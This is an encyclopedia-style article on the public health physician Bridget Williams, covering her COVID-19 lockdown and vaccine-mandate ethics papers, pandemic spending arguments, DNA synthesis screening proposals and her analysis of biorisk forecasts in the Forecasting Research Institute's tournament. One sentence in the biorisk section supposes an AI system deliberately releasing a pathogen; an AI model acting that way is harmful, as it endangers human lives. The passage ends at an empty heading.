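# The research career of Bridget Williams, from public health medicine to the Forecasting Research Institute

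## What did Bridget Williams train in and work on before forecasting?

Bridget Williams is an Australian-trained public health physician who moved through medical ethics and pandemic policy into research at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a US nonprofit that studies how to make and use forecasts on high-stakes questions. She co-wrote the institute's 2023 report on threats to humanity's survival and was first author of its 2025 study of biological risk from language models. Her career is of interest partly because forecasting research is a young field with no standard way in, and partly because its forecasters try to quantify the risk of events such as pandemics, which she trained to deal with.

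In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. A superforecaster is a generalist who has been among the most accurate forecasters in such tournaments, on questions about the near future. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### Medicine, public health and philosophy

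Williams took her medical degree at Monash University in Melbourne. She did her honours research in medical ethics at Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, part of the university's philosophy faculty, so her interest in philosophy goes back to medical school. According to the Uehiro Centre, she then did three years of clinical work before specialising in public health medicine. Her master's degree in public health is from Sydney.

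Williams trained in public health medicine through the Royal Australasian College of Physicians. Public health physicians are doctors who look after the health of a population more than that of individual patients. Their work includes tracking diseases, investigating outbreaks, planning vaccination and screening programmes, and advising governments on where effort will do the most good.

Few firm dates are available for any of this. On 7 May 2021, Rutgers University's Center for Population-Level Bioethics announced in *Bridget Williams joins CPLB as Postdoctoral Associate* (2021) that she would arrive that autumn. She was then still completing both the specialist training and a Master of Studies in Practical Ethics at Oxford. She had finished both by the time of the center's staff profile for the post, *Bridget Williams*.

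Williams later enrolled at Oxford for a DPhil (PhD) in philosophy, supervised by the bioethicist Julian Savulescu and the moral philosopher Roger Crisp. The Uehiro Centre's undated profile of her lists the doctorate as in progress and places it after her master's degree, so she cannot have started it before May 2021. It is unclear whether she has since completed it.

Before Rutgers, Williams held research posts at the Burnet Institute, a medical research institute in Melbourne, and at Monash's school of public health. During the COVID-19 pandemic she worked on the emergency responses of the Victorian Department of Health and the World Health Organization (WHO). The Rutgers announcement gives no titles or dates for these jobs, so it is hard to judge how much responsibility she had.

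Her publications are easier to trace. Bridget Williams is a common name, but the affiliations on the papers (Monash, the Uehiro Centre, Rutgers) match the positions she held, and the Uehiro Centre names the three journals that published her main papers.

### Modelling epidemics at Monash

Part of Williams's work at Monash was mathematical modelling of infectious disease. In *Estimating the long-term effects of mass screening for latent and active tuberculosis* (*International Journal of Epidemiology*, 2022), Ragonnet, Williams and colleagues examined what two screening campaigns had achieved in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific nation with close to 500 new tuberculosis cases a year per 100,000 people. In 2017 health workers set out to screen every adult on the island of Ebeye for active disease. A year later, on Majuro, they screened people of all ages for both active disease and latent infection,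 in which a person carries the bacterium without being ill but may fall ill years afterwards.

The team used a compartmental model, which sorts a simulated population into groups (here susceptible, recently infected, long infected, infectious, on treatment and recovered) and moves people between them at set rates. They fitted the uncertain rates to local data, then ran the model with and without the campaigns. For 2020, the model estimated 323 new cases and 90 deaths per 100,000 people with the campaigns, compared with 459 new cases and 139 deaths without them.

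Most of the benefit was in Majuro, where new cases fell by an estimated 47% in the model. Searching for latent infection as well as active disease seems to have been decisive. In the projections, national rounds that looked only for active disease missed the WHO's 2035 targets however often they were repeated, while rounds that looked for both met the targets when held every two or five years. A combined round every two years would bring tuberculosis below 1 case per 100,000 people around 2040. The main version of the model assumes that no immigrants have latent infection, which makes that goal easier to reach, but the team also ran a version in which up to 40% do. *Finding and treating both tuberculosis disease and latent infection*, a later review of such campaigns, repeats the finding on latent infection and includes the estimate that preventive treatment would cause few serious side effects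 compared with the illness and death it averted.

In 2020 Romain Ragonnet's group applied the same kind of modelling to COVID-19, with Williams among the co-authors. As Cameron, Williams and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ethics of selective restriction of liberty in a pandemic*, the modellers took six European countries hit hard by the first wave and searched for the pattern of contact between age groups that would produce herd immunity with the fewest deaths. Herd immunity is the point at which enough people are immune for an epidemic to shrink without restrictions on movement. The best pattern drastically cut the contacts of people over 50 and let younger people mix as normal. In the model, this led to about 47,000 deaths in the UK over 15 months, compared with about 470,000 with no measures.

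In *The ethics of age-selective restrictions for COVID-19 control*, a 2021 post on the *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog, Williams, Cameron and colleagues compared the model's projections for a start in October 2020 with the deaths that had occurred by late January. Cameron and colleagues extended the comparison to April.

| Country | Modelled deaths over six months from October 2020 | Actual deaths, October to 24 January 2021 | Actual deaths, October to 4 April 2021 |
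|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 5,000 | 10,763 | 13,153 |
| France | 28,000 | 41,212 | 64,830 |
| Italy | 45,000 | 49,567 | 75,136 |
| Spain | 23,000 | 23,650 | 43,907 |
| Sweden | 3,000 | 5,112 | 7,605 |
| UK | 48,000 | 55,906 | 84,845 |

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the modelled column assumes that a country can keep everyone over 50 apart from the rest of the population, while the other columns show results from real countries. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions would be unprecedented, that younger people might suffer lasting illness, and that new variants might arise. Experience in Victoria, their home state, was also discouraging. Trauer, Marais and colleagues (2021) noted in *Age-selective mixing to control the COVID-19 epidemic*, another post Williams co-wrote, that the state's second wave was concentrated in aged care homes despite the clear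 need to protect residents.

### The ethics of selective lockdown

Even an effective policy might be unfair. In *Why lockdown of the elderly is not ageist*, Savulescu and Cameron (2020) had proposed lifting the general lockdown and isolating only the elderly, arguing that older people are far more likely to need hospital care and to die. A 2021 article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, with James Cameron and Williams as joint first authors, developed this into a general framework for deciding when a government may restrict one group and leave others free.

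Cameron and colleagues start from the usual justification for quarantine and lockdown, John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that the state may limit a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Public health ethics commonly adds that the state should choose the least restrictive effective measure. Cameron and colleagues object that this doesn't show how to decide how much liberty to give up for how much safety, since tighter restrictions will usually save more lives. They also object that it treats every infection as equally serious, when the harm from COVID-19 depends greatly on who catches it.

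In its place they propose what they call a dualist consequentialist approach. The name refers to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that people have two sources of reasons, the good of all and their own good. A government should first ask whether a measure does more good for the population than the alternatives, after counting the loss of liberty. It should then ask how heavily the measure burdens each person subject to it, and proceed only if that burden is small compared with the benefit to others. For people over 50 in this pandemic, they argue, protection from a disease that is dangerous to them makes up for much of the burden of isolation. Younger people would lose the same freedom for much less protection.

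A measure can pass both of these checks and still be discriminatory, so Cameron and colleagues add a separate test for equality, borrowed from British human rights law. The aim must be important enough, the measure must be rationally connected to it, the restriction must go no further than necessary, and the result must strike a fair balance between the individual and the community. They suggest a fifth condition, that the group's higher risk should not be the direct result of social inequality. They give the example of densely populated public housing blocks in Australia, where the authorities confined residents for more than a week. The residents were at higher risk because they were disadvantaged, and the order added to that disadvantage.

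An old person and a young one may be equally likely to pass on the virus, so on a simple reading of Mill both should stay at home. The authors answer that the older person also threatens others by being more likely to take up a scarce hospital bed. They accept that the use of health care is no reason to restrict anyone in ordinary times, but say it can be in an emergency such as a pandemic. Without that step, the case for treating the old as a special danger to others is much weaker, though the argument that restrictions benefit the old themselves remains. The choice of figures also somewhat favours the authors' case, because they contrast a risk of death of 0.004% for people in their early twenties with 7% for those over 85, while their model draws its line at 50, where the risk differs only slightly between people just above and just below it. They do mention a line at 65, which would restrict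 fewer people and save fewer lives.

They say outright that they are not arguing for the policy, only describing the conditions that could justify it. The January blog post, with Williams as first author, is more combative. In it, she and her co-authors suggest that reluctance to accept any COVID-19 deaths may have led to more of them, and complain that vague worries about ageism had kept people from doing the analysis. They also answer the ethicists Lawrence and Harris, who had objected that confinement is harder on old people and is unjustified if other means can control the pandemic. Williams and her co-authors reply, again, that severe illness uses up hospital capacity. As for other means, they doubt that European countries could copy the strict border controls of Australia or New Zealand, and think that all the options deserve a proper comparison.

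The journal made the article its feature for the month, and Boyd (2021) introduced it and two opposing commentaries in *Science, politics, ethics and the pandemic*. Kao's *Justifiable discrimination?* revised the proportionality test and argued against selective restrictions. *A focused-protection vaccination strategy*, by Giubilini, Gupta and Heneghan, endorsed the article's reasoning and extended it to vaccines. They argued that children had little to gain from a COVID-19 vaccine, that the benefit to everyone else would be small and temporary, and that societies had already used children as a means to other people's ends by closing schools. They concluded that vaccination should be limited to the vulnerable for the time being.

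Another difficulty is that if a group's higher risk of needing hospital beds justifies confining it, the same reasoning might apply to men, some ethnic minorities or people with obesity. Cameron and colleagues had raised the case of obesity but left it partly open. Motorniak, Savulescu and Giubilini (2023) later argued in *Reelin' In The Years* that age is different because it predicts severe COVID-19 far better than sex or race does, officials can verify it, and nearly everyone grows old in turn. Their argument supports choosing age over other traits but, as they say, assumes that some lockdown is justified.

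### A vaccine mandate for those at highest risk

Once vaccines arrived, Williams applied the same idea to vaccination in a paper she wrote alone. In *The Ethics of Selective Mandatory Vaccination for COVID-19* (Williams, 2021), published in *Public Health Ethics* that December, she asked whether a government could require vaccination only of the people most likely to fall severely ill. In the US, more than 85% of people over 65 had received a first dose within six months, but coverage varied widely between counties. In October 2021, about one in ten counties still had first-dose coverage below 30% in that age group.

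Her main argument is from the harm principle, even though the joint article had found that principle inadequate. She uses the same broad notion of harm as that article. She argues that unvaccinated people at high risk endanger others by adding to the load on hospitals, which prolongs restrictions for everybody. Once those people are protected, the case for compelling the rest is much weaker. Williams adapts an image from earlier writers on vaccination, who had compared refusing a vaccine to firing a gun into a crowd. She writes that once the vulnerable are vaccinated, the bullets can hurt only some of the crowd, and those people are wearing bulletproof vests.

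She also argues that people should share the burdens of controlling an epidemic fairly, because control is a public good, like those that taxes pay for. Vaccination is a smaller burden for people at high risk from the disease, since the benefits to them plainly outweigh the risks. That balance was less certain for the young at the time, because the vaccines were less than two years old and there were reports of rare heart inflammation in young men. Williams still thought vaccination was clearly in the interest of most adults, but she doubted that people at low risk should be compelled to have it. Her position is narrower than that of Giubilini and colleagues.

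Williams uses "mandatory" to mean a requirement with a penalty short of criminal law, such as a fine, community service, a period of isolation or tedious paperwork. She would allow exemptions for people such as nursing home residents who already have little company. In response to the worry that compulsion would increase distrust of vaccines, she argues that the most damaging case would be a healthy young person harmed by a compulsory injection, which a selective mandate avoids. She rejects the charge of discrimination because age directly affects the risk, and breast and bowel cancer screening already select by age. She opposes a mandate by race because much of the difference in COVID-19 deaths between racial groups seems to come from social disadvantage, and because such a rule would deepen a distrust of medicine that has good historical grounds.

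Williams acknowledged that the argument depends on facts that could change. It assumes that age is the main driver of severe disease and that no group is especially important in spreading the virus. In an influenza pandemic, where children may do much of the spreading, the people to consider for a mandate might be quite different, and she thought fairness might then count against compelling them. The article lists her affiliations as the Uehiro Centre and Rutgers, where she was by then working on the ethics of preparing for pandemics.

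## How did Williams move from pandemic policy to the Forecasting Research Institute?

When Rutgers University's Center for Population-Level Bioethics announced Williams's appointment, it said she would study how to compare the value of preparing for pandemics with that of other work in global public health. The comparison is difficult because the benefits differ in timing and certainty. A measles vaccination programme prevents deaths every year, and researchers can count them. A stockpile of masks may go unused for decades and then prevent enormous losses in a single year, or it may never be used. Anyone comparing the two has to estimate how likely a pandemic is and how much the preparation would help.

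### The price of another pandemic

In a Twitter thread on 30 September 2022, Williams (2022) argued that governments were spending far too little on preventing pandemics. She wrote that a new World Bank fund for pandemic prevention had $1.4 billion of the $10 billion it was aiming for. The White House had asked Congress for $65 billion for pandemic preparedness the year before and received about $2 billion. Williams put the cost of COVID-19 to the US alone at $16 trillion, and argued that even if a pandemic like it came only once a century, it would be worth spending more than $100 billion a year to prevent it.

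A 1 in 100 chance each year of losing $16 trillion is an expected loss of $160 billion a year, so a country should be willing to pay up to that much for complete protection. No real programme would remove the whole risk, so a programme is worth at most $160 billion a year multiplied by the share of the risk it removes. Spending $100 billion a year breaks even if it removes about five-eighths of the expected loss. The $100 billion figure is poorly supported because the thread includes no estimate of that share. The answer is also sensitive to the assumed frequency. If such a pandemic came once in 200 years, the expected loss would be $80 billion a year, and $100 billion would be too much to pay even for complete protection.

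The argument is much stronger for the smaller sums then before Congress. If the $65 billion bought ten years of protection, it would pay for itself by reducing the expected loss over those years, $1.6 trillion, by about 4%. Williams also mentions a White House estimate that $20 billion would pay for vaccines against "prototype" pathogens, chosen to represent the main families of viruses so that developers have a head start when a related virus appears. That is one eight-hundredth of what COVID-19 cost the US, so it would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of one comparable pandemic by an eighth of a percentage point. These calculations leave out losses in other countries and the possibility of a worse pandemic. Williams thought the risk might also be rising, because climate change may bring more animal viruses into contact with people and biotechnology is making it easier to build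 pathogens.

None of this fully answers the question she took to Rutgers, because prevention can be worth more than it costs and still do less good than spending the same money on malaria, for example. Dollar losses in a rich country are also a poor guide to global health priorities.

Besides vaccines, she wanted better protective equipment that key workers could wear for long periods, and cleaner indoor air. Lamps that shine germ-killing ultraviolet light, called UVC, across the top of a room can disinfect the air that ventilation carries past. She proposed installing more of these lamps immediately while researchers studied far-UVC, a shorter-wavelength version that the skin's outer layer of dead cells absorbs. Her explanation that UVC's short wavelengths make it safer than other ultraviolet light is too simple, because conventional UVC lamps can injure eyes and skin. Installers aim them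 above people's heads for this reason.

Two days later MacAskill (2022) recommended the thread to his followers as "really excellent". William MacAskill is an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. On 2 November Williams and MacAskill (2022) published *Investing in pandemic prevention is essential to defend against future outbreaks* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about man-made threats to humanity. As its title indicates, the article made the same general case for spending more.

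### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Her next policy paper was about pandemics that people might cause, by accident or on purpose. Williams and Kane (2023) wrote *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and proposed five steps for the US government.

Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, which use it in much of modern biology and medicine, but someone could use the same service to recreate a dangerous virus. In DNA synthesis screening, a company compares each order with a database of known dangerous sequences, confirms the buyer's identity and looks into anything suspicious before shipping. In 2006 journalists at *The Guardian* showed how lax the trade was by having a piece of smallpox DNA sent to a residential address. Leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, with a common screening protocol,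 and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

Williams and Kane's case for going beyond voluntary screening is largely economic. Companies pay for screening, but most of the benefit goes to everyone else. As DNA gets cheaper to make, screening takes up a larger share of costs, and companies that screen find it harder to compete with those that don't. GeneWiz, a large provider, had declined to join the consortium because its margins were too thin. People in the industry often said that companies screened 80% of orders. Williams and Kane had seen no hard evidence for this but found it believable, since the consortium included the ten largest companies.

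They were most concerned about benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory print its own DNA and so bypass the companies that screen orders. They wanted the law to limit sales to organisations with a legitimate need and proper safety training and facilities. The machines would have to identify each user, check every request against an up-to-date database and refuse hazardous sequences to anyone without authorisation. Sellers who ignored the rules would face strict penalties. They argued for acting early, while few of the machines were in use. Staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, wrote that this argument still applied three years later in the Institute for Progress guide *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). They found nobody working full-time on securing the machines.

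Williams and Kane recommended that companies selling DNA by mail be legally required to screen both orders and customers. If that met too much opposition, they suggested a weaker rule requiring researchers funded by the US government to use DNA only from companies that screen. They took seriously the usual objection that customers would move to foreign suppliers, but thought that the US, with roughly 40% of the market, could set a norm that other countries would follow. In its summary of the paper, the Institute for Progress (2023) added that once screening is standard practice, a company that fails to screen could be liable for negligence.

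In 2024 the Biden administration adopted the weaker rule, requiring recipients of federal research funding to buy from companies that screen. It would be hard to credit Williams and Kane with this, since they traced the idea to a federal advisory board in 2006 and noted that California had passed a mild version for its state university system in 2022. They had also warned about the lack of verification and asked for a way to check that companies met the standard, but the 2024 framework let companies vouch for themselves. Later tests found that some companies claiming to screen did it badly. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace the framework, but as of June 2026 they had not released a new one.

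The framework did provide some evidence against the objection about foreign suppliers. The Sentinel Bio authors spoke to a German company that had started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US grants. One company is weak evidence, but it suggests that US research funding can influence suppliers abroad.

In June 2026 there was still no general legal duty to screen. A bipartisan bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, was in Congress. The EU had put a screening provision into its Biotech Act, Britain had named mandatory screening as a priority, and New Zealand had introduced legislation.

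Williams and Kane thought that unless every company screened its orders, a motivated person could get harmful DNA without much difficulty. The Sentinel Bio paper instead aims for 80% of companies, and argues that even a determined attacker would hesitate if they couldn't tell which companies screen. It compares this to LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Theft fell sharply in cities where LoJack was sold, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a car thief has to get away with it repeatedly, whereas an attacker might need only one successful order. Roughly 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and a few large ones could handle most of the orders while many small ones screened nothing, so the industry's claim about 80% of orders doesn't mean that the target of 80% of companies is close.

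Checking customers is the expensive part, because staff have to search by hand for evidence that a buyer is a genuine researcher. This is especially hard for buyers abroad. Williams and Kane's third recommendation was to look for ways to make these checks easier, such as a licence or a central database where customers would register their research and permits. They saw that foreign customers might refuse to register with the US government. Some American scientists might be wary too, because researchers had got into legal trouble over biological materials without doing anything illegal. Another possibility was to send every suspicious order to the FBI, but the bureau has no legal authority to collect data on transactions unless it suspects a crime.

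Software may have eased the problem more than any new register. The Sentinel Bio paper cites a study in which AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders once, the cost of the check would fall from 7–20% of the price to less than 2%.

Williams and Kane also urged the government to support international screening efforts and to negotiate with other countries that have large DNA industries, partly to protect American companies from competitors with looser rules. HHS could share its expertise and tell the developers of automated screening systems which laboratories are permitted to work with regulated pathogens. The 2026 figures make the recommendation look more important than it may have seemed at the time. Only a quarter of the companies making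 gene-length DNA are in the US, while a third are in China and 11% are in the EU. An American law alone would leave most of them free to decide whether to screen.

The last recommendation was to prepare for AI systems that could design harmful sequences unlike anything in the databases. Comparing sequences with known threats would no longer be enough, so screening systems would have to predict what a sequence does. But research that improves such predictions might also help someone design a harmful sequence, so Williams and Kane advised the government not to fund it. They preferred working with AI developers, perhaps by restricting access to the riskiest models or having developers cooperate with the groups that build screening tools.

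Sentinel Bio has taken a different approach by funding Fourth Eon Bio, a company that uses AI to screen by function. Sentinel's staff nevertheless rank AI-assisted evasion below more basic problems, because an attacker doesn't need to fool a screening system while other companies sell without one. These priorities are reasonable for now, but they don't address Williams and Kane's worry about the research itself. Williams returned to screening in her 2025 study, where she asked forecasters how much it would reduce the risk.

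### A new institute for forecasting

While Williams was writing about pandemic policy, a group around the psychologist Philip Tetlock was setting up FRI. Tetlock's earlier tournaments had identified the first superforecasters. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for his planning work in October 2021. In December 2022 it recommended about $6.3 million over three years for the new institute, according to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute*. It recommended another $10.08 million in February 2025, also over three years.

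News of the founding spread that December. *Forecasting Research Institute*, a wiki entry drawn from the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists Tetlock and "others" as the founders. Tetlock is chief scientist, Josh Rosenberg is chief executive, and the economist Ezra Karger is research director. Karger discussed the institute's work on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in the episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

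In its launch announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute said Tetlock and others had shown that some people forecast accurately under controlled conditions, but not how a government should use their forecasts. It said researchers still had to learn how to handle very unlikely events, outcomes too distant to check and subjects too complicated for a single question. The institute also wanted to work with organisations and policymakers on questions that would affect their decisions.

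The institute's planned projects included a short test to identify accurate forecasters cheaply and "conditional trees" for AI risk, in which experts look for earlier events that would change their estimate of a later catastrophe. The institute also planned to study reciprocal scoring, a way of rewarding forecasts about the far future. Organisers score people on how well they predict the answers of another group of skilled forecasters, because the actual outcome may not be known for a century. Meanwhile, the staff were analysing the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which had brought together more than 200 experts and skilled forecasters earlier in 2022.

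The Forecasting Research Institute's work overlaps with Williams's. Her argument about pandemic spending needed a probability for the next pandemic and an estimate of how much prevention would help, and the institute studies how to produce such numbers. *About FRI* lists bioweapons among the subjects for the institute's panels of forecasters and describes its conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy. Williams does not appear to have explained the move publicly, though, and the overlap does not show why she made it.

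### When Williams joined

Williams was not on the core team when the institute launched. The announcement listed Tetlock, Rosenberg, Karger, Michael Page, Tegan McCaslin and Zachary Jacobs. According to the announcement, the institute also worked with contractors and outside collaborators, and was hiring research analysts, data analysts, editors and research assistants.

Williams was working with the institute in some capacity by July 2023, when it published its report on the XPT. The publication list of Hickman, one of her co-authors, lists her as the eighth of ten authors. Five of them, including Williams, had not been in the core team seven months earlier.

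The date she left Rutgers is less clear. The Center for Population-Level Bioethics dates her post to 2021–22, but the author page for the DNA paper, which the Institute for Progress published in February 2023, still lists her as a postdoctoral associate there. The page may have been out of date, or she may have kept the affiliation after her main appointment ended. The *Bulletin*'s author note mentions only her medical specialty and Oxford doctorate, not Rutgers.

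Williams most likely joined the institute between December 2022 and July 2023. She could have started earlier as a contractor, because the institute's staff had been working on the tournament before they announced the institute. Her authorship of the report shows that she contributed to it, but not whether she was an employee at the time.

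## What did Williams contribute to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament?

Williams helped write up the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and her main contribution was an analysis of the forecasts about biological risk. The tournament ran from June to October 2022. The organisers asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and related subjects. They wanted to know whether people who disagreed about these threats could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on short-run questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust.

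### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. The organisers then put them into teams, which discussed the questions and produced a shared document. It gave the best argument for the team's median (its middle forecast), plausible arguments for higher and lower numbers, and the main points of disagreement. Superforecasters also exchanged arguments with experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts until the end of October.

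The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. For questions about years after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. For extinction from any cause, the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The two pairs of numbers are easy to confuse. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ezra Karger first gave 6% and 1% correctly as totals and later quoted them as the forecasts for AI.

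After months of debate, participants disagreed about extinction from AI nearly as much as they had at the beginning, Avital Morris wrote in the institute's post on its next steps. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because a forecast for the distant future was unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. In comments on the announcement, some participants instead blamed slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback.

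Reciprocal scoring seemed to favour the superforecasters' view, since the people who best predicted others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.24%, lower than the median superforecaster's estimate, but that group was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

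The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly about AI. It reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that over eight weeks the worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because AI risk was getting more attention after GPT-4's release, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Participants also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds, but they expected one of the best they found to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The groups were much closer on the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance of severe harm from AI and the worried group 40%.

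Williams is not one of that report's seven authors, but they thank her as one of two moderators of the discussions. This means she was working with the institute by May 2023, two months before the XPT report came out.

### What Williams wrote and checked

The XPT report does not make clear what each author did. Williams was not one of the five people who wrote the 2025 journal article based on the tournament.

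Her part in the institute's ten forum posts about the XPT is better documented. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists the whole series. Williams co-wrote the post on biological risk and *A selection of cross-cutting results from the XPT*, which appeared on 26 September 2023. She also fact-checked and copy-edited at least five others, sometimes with a colleague: Hadshar's post on AI risk, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and Morris's post on next steps. Some mistakes got through. Hadshar's posts on AI risk and timelines both swap the sizes of the two groups, giving 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

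### The forecasts about biological risk

Williams analysed the tournament's results on biorisk in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a post she wrote with the institute. Biorisk is the risk of mass harm from pathogens, whether natural, released by accident or used as weapons. The tournament had 14 questions on it, three of them compulsory.

The organisers kept the most alarming questions out of the main tournament. They feared an information hazard, the risk of spreading true information that could help someone cause harm. For example, a team giving its best arguments for how a pathogen might kill everyone could write something useful to an attacker. Hadshar says the concern came from the institute's funders. Participants instead answered these questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons, so there is no record of the arguments behind some of the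 largest disagreements.

The medians from the second survey are below. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means the world's population falling below 5,000.

| Outcome by 2100 | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 0.85% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
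| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |

Experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about natural catastrophes, and almost all their disagreement about extinction was about engineered pathogens. Williams adds the two extinction figures for each group, which gives 1.01% for experts and 0.012% for superforecasters, an 84-fold difference. For comparison, she quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 3.3% chance by 2120 of an existential catastrophe, which is a broader category than extinction.

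It is unclear how many superforecasters the 0.012% represents. Williams says that 73 completed the second survey, but her table of totals, which uses answers from that survey, gives 77. Hadshar's post gives 78 for the survey after the tournament. None of the posts explains the difference, but it would probably not change the median much.

The small number of experts is a more serious problem. Fourteen biorisk experts took the first survey and only seven took the second. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest, so the experts' 1% for engineered pathogens is one person's forecast. Williams did check whether people dropping out explained the changes between the surveys, and found the same pattern among those who completed both. Superforecasters' estimates of extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly.

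The way the institute asked for such small probabilities may also have affected the answers. In a separate survey, members of the public gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when asked for odds instead of percentages. A reader of the XPT report put the difference at a factor of a million. An institute employee, replying in a personal capacity, thought the question format would affect experts and superforecasters less. Even a much weaker effect could be large compared with an 84-fold gap.

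The main tournament included a milder outcome, a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. The experts' median forecast was 10.25% for an engineered pathogen and 8.14% for a natural one, while the superforecasters' medians were 4% and 3.63%. Teams discussing these questions usually started from the past frequency of such epidemics, which they most often put at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one by 2100 would be about 20–24%. The superforecasters' median for natural pathogens is roughly a sixth of this, and the experts' a little over a third, so both groups thought the danger had fallen a great deal.

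Most teams credited antibiotics, vaccines and disease surveillance. One team added that many of the worst epidemics had struck people with no immunity, as smallpox did in the Americas. It said that in a connected world, such an epidemic would require a new human pathogen. But faster travel, changes in land use and ageing populations could make pandemics worse. Several forecasters thought it would be easier to create dangerous pathogens than to defend against them.

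### Agreement about the causes

Williams found that the forecasters agreed much more closely on how a biological disaster might start. They estimated how many events of each kind would occur by 2050. Their estimates could be fractions because the cause of an outbreak may remain uncertain. If a panel of experts later decides there is a 30% chance that an outbreak came from a laboratory, it will count as 0.3 of an event.

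The median expert predicted 0.5 laboratory escapes that kill more than 1,000 people, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.68. For biological weapons attacks that kill more than 1,000, the experts predicted 3.4 and the superforecasters 2. For attacks that kill more than 100,000, the experts' median was zero, while the superforecasters predicted 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by other groups. Many forecasters doubted anyone would choose biological weapons, because they are costly to develop and hard to aim. Others thought a state without nuclear weapons might want biological ones as a deterrent, or a group might want to kill everyone.

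Oddly, the experts were far more worried about extinction but expected fewer very deadly attacks. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular causes, or that the experts may have had in mind causes the questions left out, such as an AI system deliberately releasing a pathogen.

The first explanation is plausible, particularly since the organisers had kept the extinction questions out of the team discussions, where someone might have noticed the mismatch. Part of the mismatch may also arise because the questions about causes stop at 2050, while those about extinction run to 2100, and an expert could expect most of the danger to come after 2050. A median of zero attacks is also consistent with the experts thinking one possible, since someone who gives an event a 1% chance may well round the expected number down to zero.

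Williams also says that every group, including the specialists, thought biorisk was less likely to cause extinction than AI or nuclear war. This is true of the superforecasters, who put the chance of extinction at 0.38% from AI and 0.074% from nuclear war. But her claim does not fit the specialists' forecasts for their own fields. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about half the biorisk experts' figure for pathogens.

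### Who the experts were

A reader of the post suspected that the institute had recruited biorisk experts who were unusually worried about catastrophe, and asked about their backgrounds. Eight of the original 14 experts were graduate students, and only one was a professor.

Williams replied that she could not identify their institutions or roles because of confidentiality, but she largely conceded the point. The institute had recruited some experts through the Effective Altruism Forum and organisations working on existential risk. She thought they were probably more concerned about such risks than attendees of the Global Health Security Conference, but said it was unclear what a representative sample of biorisk experts would look like.

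She then corrected the post to say that the experts were unlikely to be representative of the field, rather than that they "may not" be, and stated explicitly that the institute had recruited through organisations working on existential risk. The XPT report supports the correction well, since about 42% of all the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. This weakens the case for treating the 1.01% estimate as the view of biosecurity specialists in general. But it doesn't show that the estimate is too high, since people may work on existential risk because they have good reasons to worry about it.

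Williams did not say which group to believe. Superforecasters had earned their reputation on short-run questions, and nobody knew whether their skill extended to questions about 2100. She suggested asking more questions that would resolve soon, such as what share of DNA companies screen their orders, and asking how particular policies would change the risk.

### How accurate the forecasts were

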